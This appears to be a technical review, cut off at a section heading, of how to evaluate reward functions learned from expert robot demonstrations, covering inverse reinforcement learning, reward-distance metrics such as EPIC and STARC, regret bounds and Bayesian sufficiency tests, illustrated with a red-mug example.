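# Evaluating reward functions learned from expert demonstrations when true task progress cannot be measured

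## Learned reward models and the missing measure of progress

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns to maximise the total. Engineers have traditionally written these functions by hand, one for each task. A learned reward model replaces the handwritten function with one that researchers usually fit to expert demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or a skilled controller doing the task successfully. It is hard to tell whether a reward model is good because, for most real tasks, nobody has the correct numbers to compare with its output.

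Suppose a robot arm is given the instruction "put the red mug on the shelf", and its reward model must return a score between 0 and 1 at every moment. The score should be 0 when the mug is on the table and the arm is at rest, and 1 when the mug is upright on the shelf and the gripper is open. It is less clear whether the score should be 0.3 or 0.5 when the gripper has just closed around the handle. If the mug then slips halfway up and lands on its side on the table, people agree that the score should drop but have no figure for how much. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) discuss almost the same case, a cup that falls on its way to a shelf. They observe that the remaining progress is hard to quantify, but clearly lower than it was just before the fall. Such a loss of progress is a regression of the task.

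### Rewards, returns and experts

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, for instance a neural network that turns camera images into arm movements. A trajectory is the recorded course of one attempt, and a trajectory that comes from running a policy is a rollout. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, write the expected return of a policy π under a reward function r as

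J(π, r) = E[ r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(sₙ) ]

where s₁ to sₙ are the successive states of an attempt with n steps, and E is the average over the attempts that the policy produces. Many researchers also discount later rewards: they multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ a little below 1, so that a mug on the shelf after five seconds is worth more than the same mug after fifty.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from r and looks for a good π. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the other way. It starts from demonstrations, assumes that the expert's behaviour is good under some unknown reward, and infers that reward. With πᴱ for the expert's policy, the classical objective is

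max over r, min over π, of [ J(πᴱ, r) − J(π, r) ]

For each candidate reward, the inner minimum picks the rival policy that earns the most. The outer maximum then picks the reward under which the expert compares best with its strongest rival. At a perfect solution, the expert's return is at least as high as any other policy's. This condition is weak, because a reward of zero everywhere also meets it, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out.

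Most recent reward models for robots skip this optimisation. Their developers use a rule to assign a number to each frame or clip of a demonstration, then train a network to reproduce those numbers. The network is usually a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video and text as input and answers in text. This approach is practical, but comparing the network's outputs with the training labels shows only how well it has learned the rule, not whether the rule tracks progress on the task.

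### One reward model, many instructions

In embodied instruction following, an agent with a real or simulated body must carry out a command given in words, using what its cameras show. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) noted that wider use of this setting needs an automatic way to tell whether the agent has completed the task in the instruction. Writing a separate reward function for every possible sentence is infeasible, so the reward function takes the instruction as an input. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, define an embodied reward model as a map from a sequence of observations and a free-form instruction to a sequence of rewards, one for each time step.

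Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) described an early learned reward model in *From Language to Goals*. They argued for learning rewards instead of policies, using the command "go to the fruit bowl" as an example. A policy needs a different route in every house, while a reward function that detects the fruit bowl works in all of them. They trained one network on commands of the form "go to X" or "move X to Y" in simulated houses, using a collection of 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts. Their method, a probabilistic form of inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the probability of an expert producing a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. It adjusts the reward to make the recorded demonstrations as likely as possible. Each adjustment requires the optimal policy under the current reward, so the researchers turned the houses into grids on which a computer could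 calculate that policy exactly.

When a reward model takes an instruction as input, a video's score depends on that instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that places a pepper in a pot on the stove. The video is a success under the original instruction. It gets partial credit under an instruction to place the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did at least handle the pepper, and no credit under an instruction to clean the pot.

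A reward model can overfit to the demonstrations in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose it gives high scores to any smooth reach, grasp and release. On videos of a red mug being put on a shelf, with the matching instruction, its output may look flawless. But it will also reward a robot that shelves the blue mug instead, which is a wrong-object failure. The model scores how closely a video resembles the demonstrations. Testing it on those same demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, because the motions it rewards there also complete the task.

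### Why nobody has the true score

The obvious way to evaluate a learned reward model is to compare it with the ground truth, meaning the true reward or the true degree of completion. A simulator can often supply this because it stores the position of every object. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the poses and distances that define progress are hard to obtain in the real world. A laboratory can fit a mug with markers and a shelf with a contact sensor, but doing so for every object in every kitchen is impractical. Even when every position is known, a rule for "the cloth is folded" or "the liquid is in the glass" is awkward to write in terms of the thousands of particles that a simulator uses to represent cloth and liquid.

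A camera image is a poor substitute for the missing state. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe progress as a hidden quantity that depends on history and on the task. If a robot has to move several objects, its first and second pick can look nearly identical, even though more of the task is done by the second.

A task can also be completed in different ways. The robot might push a plate aside before it lifts the mug, or lift the mug first and then look for a gap. A progress scale derived from one demonstration can wrongly give the other route a lower score. Differences in timing cause a similar problem. If one demonstrator spends half the recording lining up the gripper and another does it in two seconds, the grasp falls at very different fractions of the two videos, though the task has advanced equally far in both.

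Tasks also have requirements that no sensor measures. Tian and colleagues filmed a robot that was instructed to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot lifts the lid and moves it towards the table, but knocks it into the bowl on the way. Judged by distance to the final position, the attempt goes well throughout, but a person watching sees a failure. People count safety, gentleness and a stable grip as part of doing the job properly, and a position reading measures none of them.

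People can label progress frame by frame, but this is expensive, and annotators differ. Nie and colleagues did not ask their annotators for percentages. For successful recordings without stalls or setbacks, they calculated progress from elapsed time. In the others, annotators marked each event, such as a stall or an unrecovered loss, and recorded its type, its time span and a reference state to compare it with. On 8,146 real-robot trajectories, labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and independent human labels agreed on the main category in 87.56% of cases. This is decent agreement on a coarse question, and agreement on a percentage for every frame would presumably be lower. Tian and colleagues, who also had no dense true rewards, used human comparisons of whole rollouts as their ground truth.

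Simulated benchmarks avoid most of this, so researchers usually test methods there first. Lee and colleagues began in Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They labelled episodes with the simulator's own reward, trained a VLM on the labels, and measured the true success rate of policies trained on the VLM's scores. Sapora and colleagues trained policies on learned rewards in the physics simulator MuJoCo and compared their returns with those of policies trained on the true reward. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used the simulated benchmark Meta-World because failed and half-successful rollouts are quick to collect there.

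Still, a simulator's reward is "true" only in the sense that the benchmark's designers defined it. It covers only the properties that the program represents, so close agreement with it doesn't show how a reward model will respond to real cameras, clutter and mistakes.

### Where the training labels come from

Progress labels are easiest to get from elapsed time. For ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues take a successful video of T frames and give frame t the label t/T, so the middle frame counts as half done. If they pair the video with an instruction for another task, every frame gets zero. Because successful videos never contain a setback, the researchers also cut a video at a random frame and append some of the preceding frames in reverse order, with falling labels. Footage of a robot grasping a cup, played backward, looks much like a robot dropping it. Nie and colleagues object that these edits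 cannot add states missing from the original recording, such as a mug lying on its side.

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) labels pairs of moments by the change in progress between them. People mark keyframes that divide each expert recording into sub-tasks, and each sub-task gets an equal share of a 0-to-1 progress scale, however long it lasted. The label for a pair, called a "hop", divides a gain by the progress that remained and a loss by the progress already made. Going from 0.4 to 0.7 is a hop of +0.5, because the gain is half of the remaining 0.6, and falling from 0.7 to 0.35 is a hop of −0.5, because half of the progress is lost. The reward model also receives images of the initial state and the goal, and its training data come from about 3,400 hours of video.

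*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents VLAC, which likewise takes two images and returns a signed change, but uses timestamps without keyframes. The label is the gap between the two frames divided by the number of frames left after the first, so in a 100-frame video, the step from frame 20 to frame 60 is labeled 40/80, or 0.5. Pairs in reverse order provide negative labels, and a second output indicates whether the task is done.

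RoboReward grades a whole episode from 1 (the final state shows no change relevant to the goal) to 5 (the final state meets every requirement). Lee and colleagues give successful demonstrations a 5. They create examples with lower grades by cutting the same videos short or pairing them with a different instruction, and they add real policy rollouts that human evaluators had scored.

Failed attempts are plentiful, but it is hard to define a progress value for each of their frames. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons instead. Frames of expert videos keep the label t/T, but failed attempts get no progress labels. The network is shown a failed attempt and an expert trajectory for the same instruction, and is trained to pick the expert's as better. A third output estimates for each frame whether the task has succeeded. The training set contains over a million trajectories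 from 21 types of robot.

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward training. It gives an off-the-shelf VLM the video so far and a statement that the video shows a robot completing the instructed task, then asks whether the statement is true. The reward is the log probability that the VLM assigns to the word "True". An earlier training-free method, GVL, instead prompts a VLM to write progress scores for shuffled frames. In both cases, the standard of success is whatever the VLM learned in its general training, which nobody designed for this purpose.

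### Five kinds of output

Comparing these numbers does not show which reward model is most accurate, because they can measure different things. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and sorts them into five families by what their outputs are meant to measure. For the dropped mug, the correct outputs can differ widely between families.

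| Family | Question | Examples | Reasonable output just after the mug falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | RoboReward | A low grade, if the episode ends there |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | ReWiND, TOPReward | A lower score than before the fall |
| Relative | Which is better? | Robo-Dopamine | A negative hop from "before" to "after" |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it at, and how well is it going? | RynnValue, which predicts the seconds to completion | More seconds to go |
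| Hybrid | What happened, and on what evidence? | Robometer, VLAC | Several of these answers, each from its own output |

Some temporal value models predict the return that a particular policy can still expect. If that policy is good at picking up fallen mugs, its expected return may hardly change when a mug drops, so a nearly constant prediction is correct. The same prediction would be an error for a model of absolute progress. A score of 0.6 can likewise mean the share of the task completed, a probability of success, or a point on a preference scale where only the order is meaningful.

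The demands on a reward model also depend on how its score is used. To choose the best of ten finished attempts, the model only needs to rank them correctly, but a policy trained on the score may find and exploit behaviour that the model overrates.

### What can stand in for the ground truth

Researchers therefore rely on mathematical argument and on proxy metrics, which they measure in place of the ground truth. Several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations, and proofs can establish which ones do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyses this ambiguity in general form. Held-out demonstrations test whether the learned reward accounts for expert behaviour outside its training data. Value-order correlation (VOC) compares scores with the order of frames in expert videos, a quick check on whether scores rise with time. Rankings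 of whole trajectories, from people or a simulator, show whether better attempts earn higher returns. Recordings of real failures and reversals show whether the score falls when progress is lost. A counterfactual instruction, altered so that the recorded behaviour no longer fulfils it, tests whether the score depends on the instruction at all. Researchers can train a policy on the reward and record what it does, but the result also depends on the learning algorithm and the policy's starting point.

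## What can be proved without knowing the true reward

Proofs about rewards learned from demonstrations don't require a measurement of the true reward. One of the earliest results, a discouraging one, was that even unlimited recordings of an expert fit more than one reward. Later work shows which rewards remain possible and, under some assumptions about the expert, proves a limit on how much a robot can lose by acting on the wrong one.

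### Three explanations for one red mug

Suppose every demonstration shows a person picking up a red mug from the table on the left side of a room, while the table on the right stands empty. At least three simple rewards explain this behaviour:

- The red-mug reward pays 1 for picking up a red mug, wherever it stands.
- The left-table reward pays 1 for picking up anything at all from the left table.
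- The left-mug reward pays 1 for picking up a mug of any colour from the left table.

The person earns 1 under each of these rewards, and no other behaviour in that room earns more. The robot then enters a new room, where the red mug is on the right table and a blue mug is on the left. It has time to pick up only one mug. A policy's regret is how much less return it earns than the best possible policy under the true reward, so it depends on which reward the person had in mind.

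| True reward | Best return in the new room | Return from going left | Regret of going left | Regret of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left table | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left mug | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Going left is either entirely correct or a complete failure, and the demonstrations don't show which. They also don't distinguish the left-table reward from the left-mug reward. Telling those two apart would require a room with, for example, a bowl on the left table.

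Ng and Russell's early paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. It called degeneracy, the fact that many rewards fit the same policy, a key issue. The zero reward belongs to every such set. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Ng and Russell therefore treated the choice of a reward as an optimisation problem, since a useful reward should clearly separate desired from undesired policies. That requirement rules out the zero reward, but it does not distinguish between the three rewards for the mug, because in the demonstrated room going left beats going right by exactly 1 under each of them.

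### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying a reward by any positive constant multiplies every return by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, and shaping adds the discounted change in that number to the reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

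Here s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, because each step adds the potential of the state it reaches and the next step subtracts it. Only the potential of the starting state and a last term remain, and the last term shrinks to zero as the trajectory gets longer. A policy can't change its starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount.

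Suppose the robot needs one step to reach the table and another to grasp the mug, with rewards of 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Shaping then assigns a potential of 2 to the state "hand at the table" and a potential of 0 to the start and the end. The reward for reaching the table becomes 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the reward for grasping the mug becomes 1 − 2 = −1. The return is 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9, as before. The shaped reward leads to the same best policy as the original, even though it looks broken on a plot because it penalises the robot for grasping the mug. Inspecting a learned reward step by step can therefore be misleading.

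*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that rescaling and shaping a reward always preserve the best policy. Any other transformation may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless one knows more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) extends this result, showing that shaping remains the only safe addition to a reward even with certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment responds to actions.

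A progress model nearly fits this formula if the robot's reward at each step is the rise in its progress score, with the score as Φ. Proper shaping requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends, but a progress score should be 1 at the end of a success and lower at the end of a failure. Without discounting, such a reward affects the choice between policies only through the score at the final state. Errors in the middle of an attempt cancel out of the return, although they can still slow learning or lead to a worse policy.

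### What the expert's mistakes reveal

How much ambiguity remains depends on how the expert behaves. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues determined how much remains for several kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. By their test, the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Otherwise, no algorithm can guarantee the right result from that data.

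A perfect expert reveals only which actions are best. Any reward that makes the same actions best in the same states will fit, even if it gets the cost of every mistake wrong. An imperfect expert can reveal more. Researchers often assume a "Boltzmann-rational" expert, who picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(β · Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert approaches perfection. With β = 3, an expert who stands to gain 1 by going left instead of right goes left about 95% of the time. If the gain were 2, the figure would be 99.8%. The rate of mistakes therefore carries information about the stakes, while a perfect expert goes left every time in both cases. This only works if β is known, because doubling the reward and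 halving β produces the same behaviour.

Unlimited data from such an expert still leave the reward undetermined in two ways. One is shaping, and the other is what Skalse and his co-authors call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a reach for the mug succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise knocks it over. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for knocking it over averages 0.9, but so does a reward of 0.8 for success and 1.8 for knocking it over, so the two can't be distinguished from any behaviour in that kitchen. On a slippery table where half of all reaches fail, the first reward averages 0.5 and the second 1.3, so the second favours reaches that fail more often. The general theorem is that when a reward depends on the outcome state and the data don't rule out S′-redistribution, the learned reward can take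 practically any average value for actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment. A reward learned in a simulator with slightly wrong physics is exposed to this problem.

The mug example involves a simpler gap. Recordings constrain the reward in states that the expert visits. Elsewhere, the only constraint is that the reward must not make it attractive to leave the expert's path. No expert visited the new room, so more recordings of the old room do not help there, even though they improve the estimate in other ways. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that for rewards built as weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. But the proof scales the error in each direction in the space of weights by how strongly the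 data identify that direction. In the old room, "red" and "on the left" always occur together, so shifting weight from one to the other does not change the expert's behavior. An error in that direction counts as zero, so the theorem allows it to remain however many trajectories are recorded there.

Data from several different environments can narrow the set, as the *Invariance* analysis also notes. For the mug, this means filming in rooms where colour and position do not coincide. Skalse and his co-authors assume unlimited data and a correct model of the expert, but acknowledge that people are rarely perfect or exactly Boltzmann-rational.

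### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Because so many rewards are equivalent, even comparing a learned reward with a known true one takes some care. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that subtracting one from the other is an unreliable test of whether they rank policies alike. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it numerically far from the original without changing how it ranks any policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

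Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that avoids this without training a policy. It takes three steps:

1. Remove the shaping. EPIC replaces each reward with a standard version:

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over the draws. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers the first term and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. The term with s′ cancels the effect of the next state's potential in the same way.
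2. EPIC normalises each standard reward by shifting it to an average of zero and scaling it to a common spread over a chosen sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Rescaling a reward then makes no difference.
3. EPIC computes the correlation ρ between the two normalised rewards and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

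The distance depends heavily on which transitions are chosen in the second step. Consider the red-mug and left-table rewards, with going left and going right equally common in each room. The two rewards agree on both actions in the old room and disagree on both in the new one. Shaping doesn't affect the comparison, because each episode consists of one choice and both rewards have the same average in each room. If all transitions come from the old room, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. If half come from each room, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71. If 99% come from the old room, the distance is only 0.1, but a robot trained on the left-table reward would still fetch the wrong mug in every new room.

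Gleave and colleagues account for coverage in their main theorem. For a true reward R and a learned reward at EPIC distance D from it, the regret of the policy that is optimal under the learned reward is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is the factor by which the coverage distribution would have to grow to include everything that the two optimal policies do. If either policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no finite K exists and the theorem offers no protection. Spreading the coverage evenly avoids that, but K can then be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 100 states and 4 actions that is 40,000. With γ = 0.95, the multiplier in front of ‖R‖₂ · D can reach 12.8 million. The bound proves that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it rarely gives a useful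 figure for a distance of 0.1.

EPIC's first step also has a practical flaw. It pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward on transitions that cannot happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward has never encountered anything like this, so its output there is arbitrary, and EPIC mixes these arbitrary numbers into the distance. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to predict which states can follow:

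C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

S′ is now a plausible successor of s, and S″ a plausible successor of s′. The remaining steps are the same as in EPIC. The last term still includes some unlikely transitions, because S″ follows from s′ and not from S′, but they are much closer to physical reality than teleportation. In simulated navigation with several agents and simulated manipulation with a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than the baselines. Unlike EPIC, however, DARD depends on the environment, so it suits a robot whose physics will stay the same, but not one that is about to get a different body or move onto a slippery floor.

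### A tighter distance, and what it still needs

The STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison) of Skalse and colleagues remove both shaping and S′-redistribution. One way to do this is to fix any policy π, for instance one that acts at random, and compute its expected future return V from each state. The standard reward is then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

with S′ drawn from the real successors of s under a. Dividing the result by its size removes the scale, and an ordinary distance between the two normalised rewards completes the calculation.

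Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee than EPIC's. Write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under rewards R₁ and R₂, and d for their STARC distance. Suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good according to R₂. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d

for some constant U. The left side is what the switch costs under R₁, and the bracket on the right is the gap between the best and worst returns available. The inequality covers any pair of policies that meets the condition, including ones that are far from optimal. A matching lower bound ensures that a large distance always comes with some switch that does real damage. EPIC has neither property. Its bound scales with the size of the rewards instead of the range of achievable returns, so a robot could lose nearly everything there was to gain and still satisfy it. EPIC can also assign a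 positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments. In a world that jumps to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and regret is always zero. This is compatible with the STARC result, because a STARC distance is defined for a particular environment and would also be zero in that random world. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this dependence a meaningful limitation, since one can use the transitions of the environment where the reward will be used. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but harder for a robot that will work in kitchens where nobody has sampled the transitions.

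They also tested the metrics on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC's correlation with actual regret was 0.778, DARD's was 0.782, and a similarly built STARC metric's was 0.856. Replacing EPIC's measures of size and distance with less suitable ones lowered its correlation to 0.052. In a simulated robot arm with continuous motion, where sampling has to replace exact calculation, the STARC metric put four alternative rewards in the expected order. But it estimated a distance of about 0.9 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, instead of the correct 0. Researchers can use such estimates to rank rewards, but the estimates are too inaccurate to use in the regret bound.

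All three distances compare a learned reward with a reference, which most real tasks lack. If people can query the true reward a limited number of times, Gleave and colleagues suggest building a good proxy once and comparing all later models with it. A model's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the proxy plus the proxy's error. Otherwise, learned rewards can only be compared with one another and sorted into clusters. Gleave and colleagues expect larger clusters to be correct more often, since several methods arrived at a similar result.

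The mug example casts doubt on this. In the two rooms, the left-table and left-mug rewards have a distance of zero and form a cluster of two, while the red-mug reward is in a cluster by itself. If the person wanted the red mug, the larger cluster is wrong. Ten networks trained on the same recordings may well share an error, particularly if they started from the same pretrained vision-language model. Close agreement between them is evidence that training gives repeatable results, but those results can still be wrong. A large distance is more informative, because two rewards that rank policies differently cannot both be correct.

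### Small error, large regret

A reference reward on the training data alone does not settle the matter either. Skalse and colleagues note that accuracy on a test set only covers the distribution of data in that set, and that optimising the reward necessarily changes the distribution. A short calculation makes the connection between error and regret explicit. Let ε be the average absolute error of a learned reward on the training distribution. Suppose that neither the truly best policy nor the best policy under the learned reward makes any transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the training data. The learned reward then misjudges the return of each policy by at most Kε/(1 − γ). The regret is at most the sum of the two misjudgements:

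regret ≤ 2Kε / (1 − γ)

Low error therefore limits regret only if K is small, which requires the training data to contain many examples of the transitions both policies will make. Suppose the true reward is the red-mug reward, the learned one is the left-table reward, and 1% of the training transitions come from rooms like the new one, split evenly between left and right. The average error is only 0.01. A robot in the new room makes one particular transition every time, but that transition appears only once in every 200 training transitions, so K is 200. With one choice per episode there is no discounting, so the bound on regret is 2 × 200 × 0.01 = 4, and the actual regret is 1, the worst possible.

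Cutting the share of such rooms to 0.1% lowers the error to 0.001 and raises K to 2,000, so the bound stays at 4 and the regret stays at 1. At a share of zero, the error is zero and there is no bound. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not change these figures. More varied data would help, as would a policy that stays close to what the data contain.

### Keeping all the candidates

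In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a robot assigns a probability to each candidate reward instead of choosing one, and updates the probabilities as demonstrations arrive. By Bayes' rule, the new (posterior) probability of a reward is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the demonstration under that reward. Most methods calculate the probability of the demonstration using the Boltzmann-rational expert described above.

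Each of the three mug rewards starts with a probability of one third. With β = 3, an expert in the old room goes left with a probability of 95% under all three rewards. Every demonstration there multiplies the three probabilities by the same factor, so after normalization each stays at one third. Demonstrations recorded after the mug is moved can change these probabilities.

| Evidence so far | Red mug | Left table | Left mug |
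|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1,000 demonstrations in the old room | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| One more in the new room, where the person takes the red mug from the right | 0.909 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| A second one in the new room | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

After 1,000 identical demonstrations, going left in the new room has an expected regret of 1/3 and going right has 2/3, so a robot that maximises its expected return goes left. It does so only because the list happens to contain two rewards that favour the left and one that favours the right. If we merged the left-table and left-mug rewards into a single entry and gave the two resulting entries equal odds, the robot would be indifferent.

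Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the whole distribution to bound the risk. Their method draws many rewards from the posterior, finds the best policy for each, and records how much the robot's own policy would lose under that reward. It then sorts the losses and takes a high quantile, known in finance as the value at risk. With 1,000 samples, the 95% value at risk is roughly the 950th loss in ascending order. To allow for sampling error, the method uses about the 961st instead, which gives 95% confidence that the estimate is not too low. For the mug, the 95% value at risk of going right is 1 at first and still 1 after one demonstration in the new room, because a 9% chance of failure remains. It drops to 0 after the second demonstration.

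Brown and Niekum tested their bound on 200 random 9-by-9 grid worlds, in which a simulated expert crossed terrain with unknown penalties. The average bound on the loss was 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. The true loss was below the bound in 98% of cases. An older bound by Syed and Schapire, which does not use the likelihood of each reward, would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

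Their driving experiment addresses the worry about overfitting to the demonstrations more directly. It used a single recording of safe driving to rank three policies: one that avoids collisions but prefers the right-hand lane, one that ignores other cars, and one that tries to hit them. The value-at-risk bound ranked them correctly. A simpler bound, based on how often each policy shares features with the recording, put the policy that ignores other cars first and the safe one last. The recorded driver had used all the lanes, and so did the two dangerous policies, so they resembled the recording in lane position, the feature that appeared most often, despite differing in how they treated other cars.

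### When has the robot seen enough?

With such a bound, a robot can decide for itself when to stop asking for demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define demonstrations D as sufficient when

P( regret ≤ ε | D ) ≥ α

for a chosen tolerance ε and confidence α. Since raw regret depends on the scale of the reward, they divide it by the gap between the best policy and a random one. A score of 0 then means optimal and 1 means no better than random. In the new room, going left scores 2 if the person wanted the red mug, since even a random choice would find it half the time.

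Two simpler rules served as baselines for the Bayesian rule. The convergence rule stops when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations in a row. The validation rule stops when the policy reproduces every action in a held-out set. Both would stop too early in the mug example, because a policy that goes left is stable and matches every recording from the old room. In grid and driving simulations, the Bayesian rule identified sufficiency almost perfectly and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation rule. The convergence rule was much less accurate. Across all the experiments, however, the Bayesian and validation rules did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the Bayesian rule's only clear advantage over validation was that it needed fewer demonstrations.

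Eleven people also taught a simulated agent. They had to demonstrate actions in 22% of a grid's states with the Bayesian rule, compared with 45% with the convergence rule and 64% with the validation rule. They rated the policies from the Bayesian rule slightly higher, but the difference was again not significant.

The robot can also choose the situation for the next demonstration. For the mug, another demonstration in the old room has an expected information gain of zero, while one in the new room yields about 0.66 of the 0.92 bits needed to settle whether the person wants the red mug. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with PAC-EIG, a method that selects the demonstration expected to reveal the most about where the current policy goes wrong. It doesn't try to pin down the exact value of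 a reward once the best action is clear.

An earlier method queried the expert in states where the expert's next action was hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues show that this can fail when there is a "jail" state, which no action can leave. All actions there are equally good, so the expert picks among them at random, and the earlier method queries the jail forever without learning anything. Methods related to PAC-EIG, which target the reward or the regret directly, found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

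Bajgar and colleagues also prove a limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed before the regret is below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. It is the first such guarantee for active learning from an imperfect expert. With S states and A actions, and h for the initial uncertainty, the limit is

4 · h · A² · (A − 1)³ · S / ( δ · (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² )

For a grid of 100 cells with four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both tolerances at 0.1, this comes to more than a trillion demonstrations. In an experiment on a grid that size, a variant of the method that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the same tolerances within 50 demonstrations. The theorem guarantees that the process ends, but the evidence that it ends quickly comes from experiments.

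### What the bounds take for granted

The bounds depend on a correct estimate of the expert's reliability. Brown and Niekum simulated an expert who acted at random 20% of the time. The bounds held when the method assumed a reliability (β) between 1 and 10. When it assumed 50, it treated slips as deliberate choices, and the bounds often fell below the true loss. In the mug example, a β of 10 would raise the red-mug reward to 0.9999 after a single demonstration in the new room, even if the person had reached for the wrong table. Trinh and colleagues' rule tolerated more noise. It produced false declarations of sufficiency in fewer than 5% of cases until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The suboptimal share in their user study was lower, at 14% in the grid and 8% in the driving task.

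The expected loss also depends on the robot's starting situations. If the list of these contains only copies of the old room, going left has zero regret under all three rewards, and the robot reports that it is ready. The method can detect the risk in the new room only if someone has already added such rooms to the list.

Computation is another obstacle, because Brown and Niekum's method solves the task again for each sampled reward. This is quick in a small grid, but for a robot arm with cameras, each solution could require a full training run. The experiments described here used grids, simple driving and two small continuous simulations, and none involved a reward model that takes video as input.

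Finally, the true reward has to be among the candidates. Brown and Niekum, like Trinh and colleagues, assume that it is a weighted sum of known features and that the robot perceives the same features as the person. Suppose the person wanted a clean mug, and the red one happened to be clean in every demonstration. If the robot has no feature for cleanliness, the probability of the red-mug reward still climbs to 0.995 and the bound still drops to zero. With such a feature, the clean-mug and red-mug rewards would stay tied until someone demonstrated the task with a dirty red mug.

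## Fit to held-out expert demonstrations

The oldest practical check on a learned reward uses only demonstrations. A researcher sets aside some expert trajectories before training, then tests whether the reward scores them high and other trajectories low. The check is easy to run and doesn't require the true reward. Its value depends on where the other trajectories come from and how much the held-out demonstrations differ from those used in training.

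### The likelihood of an unseen demonstration

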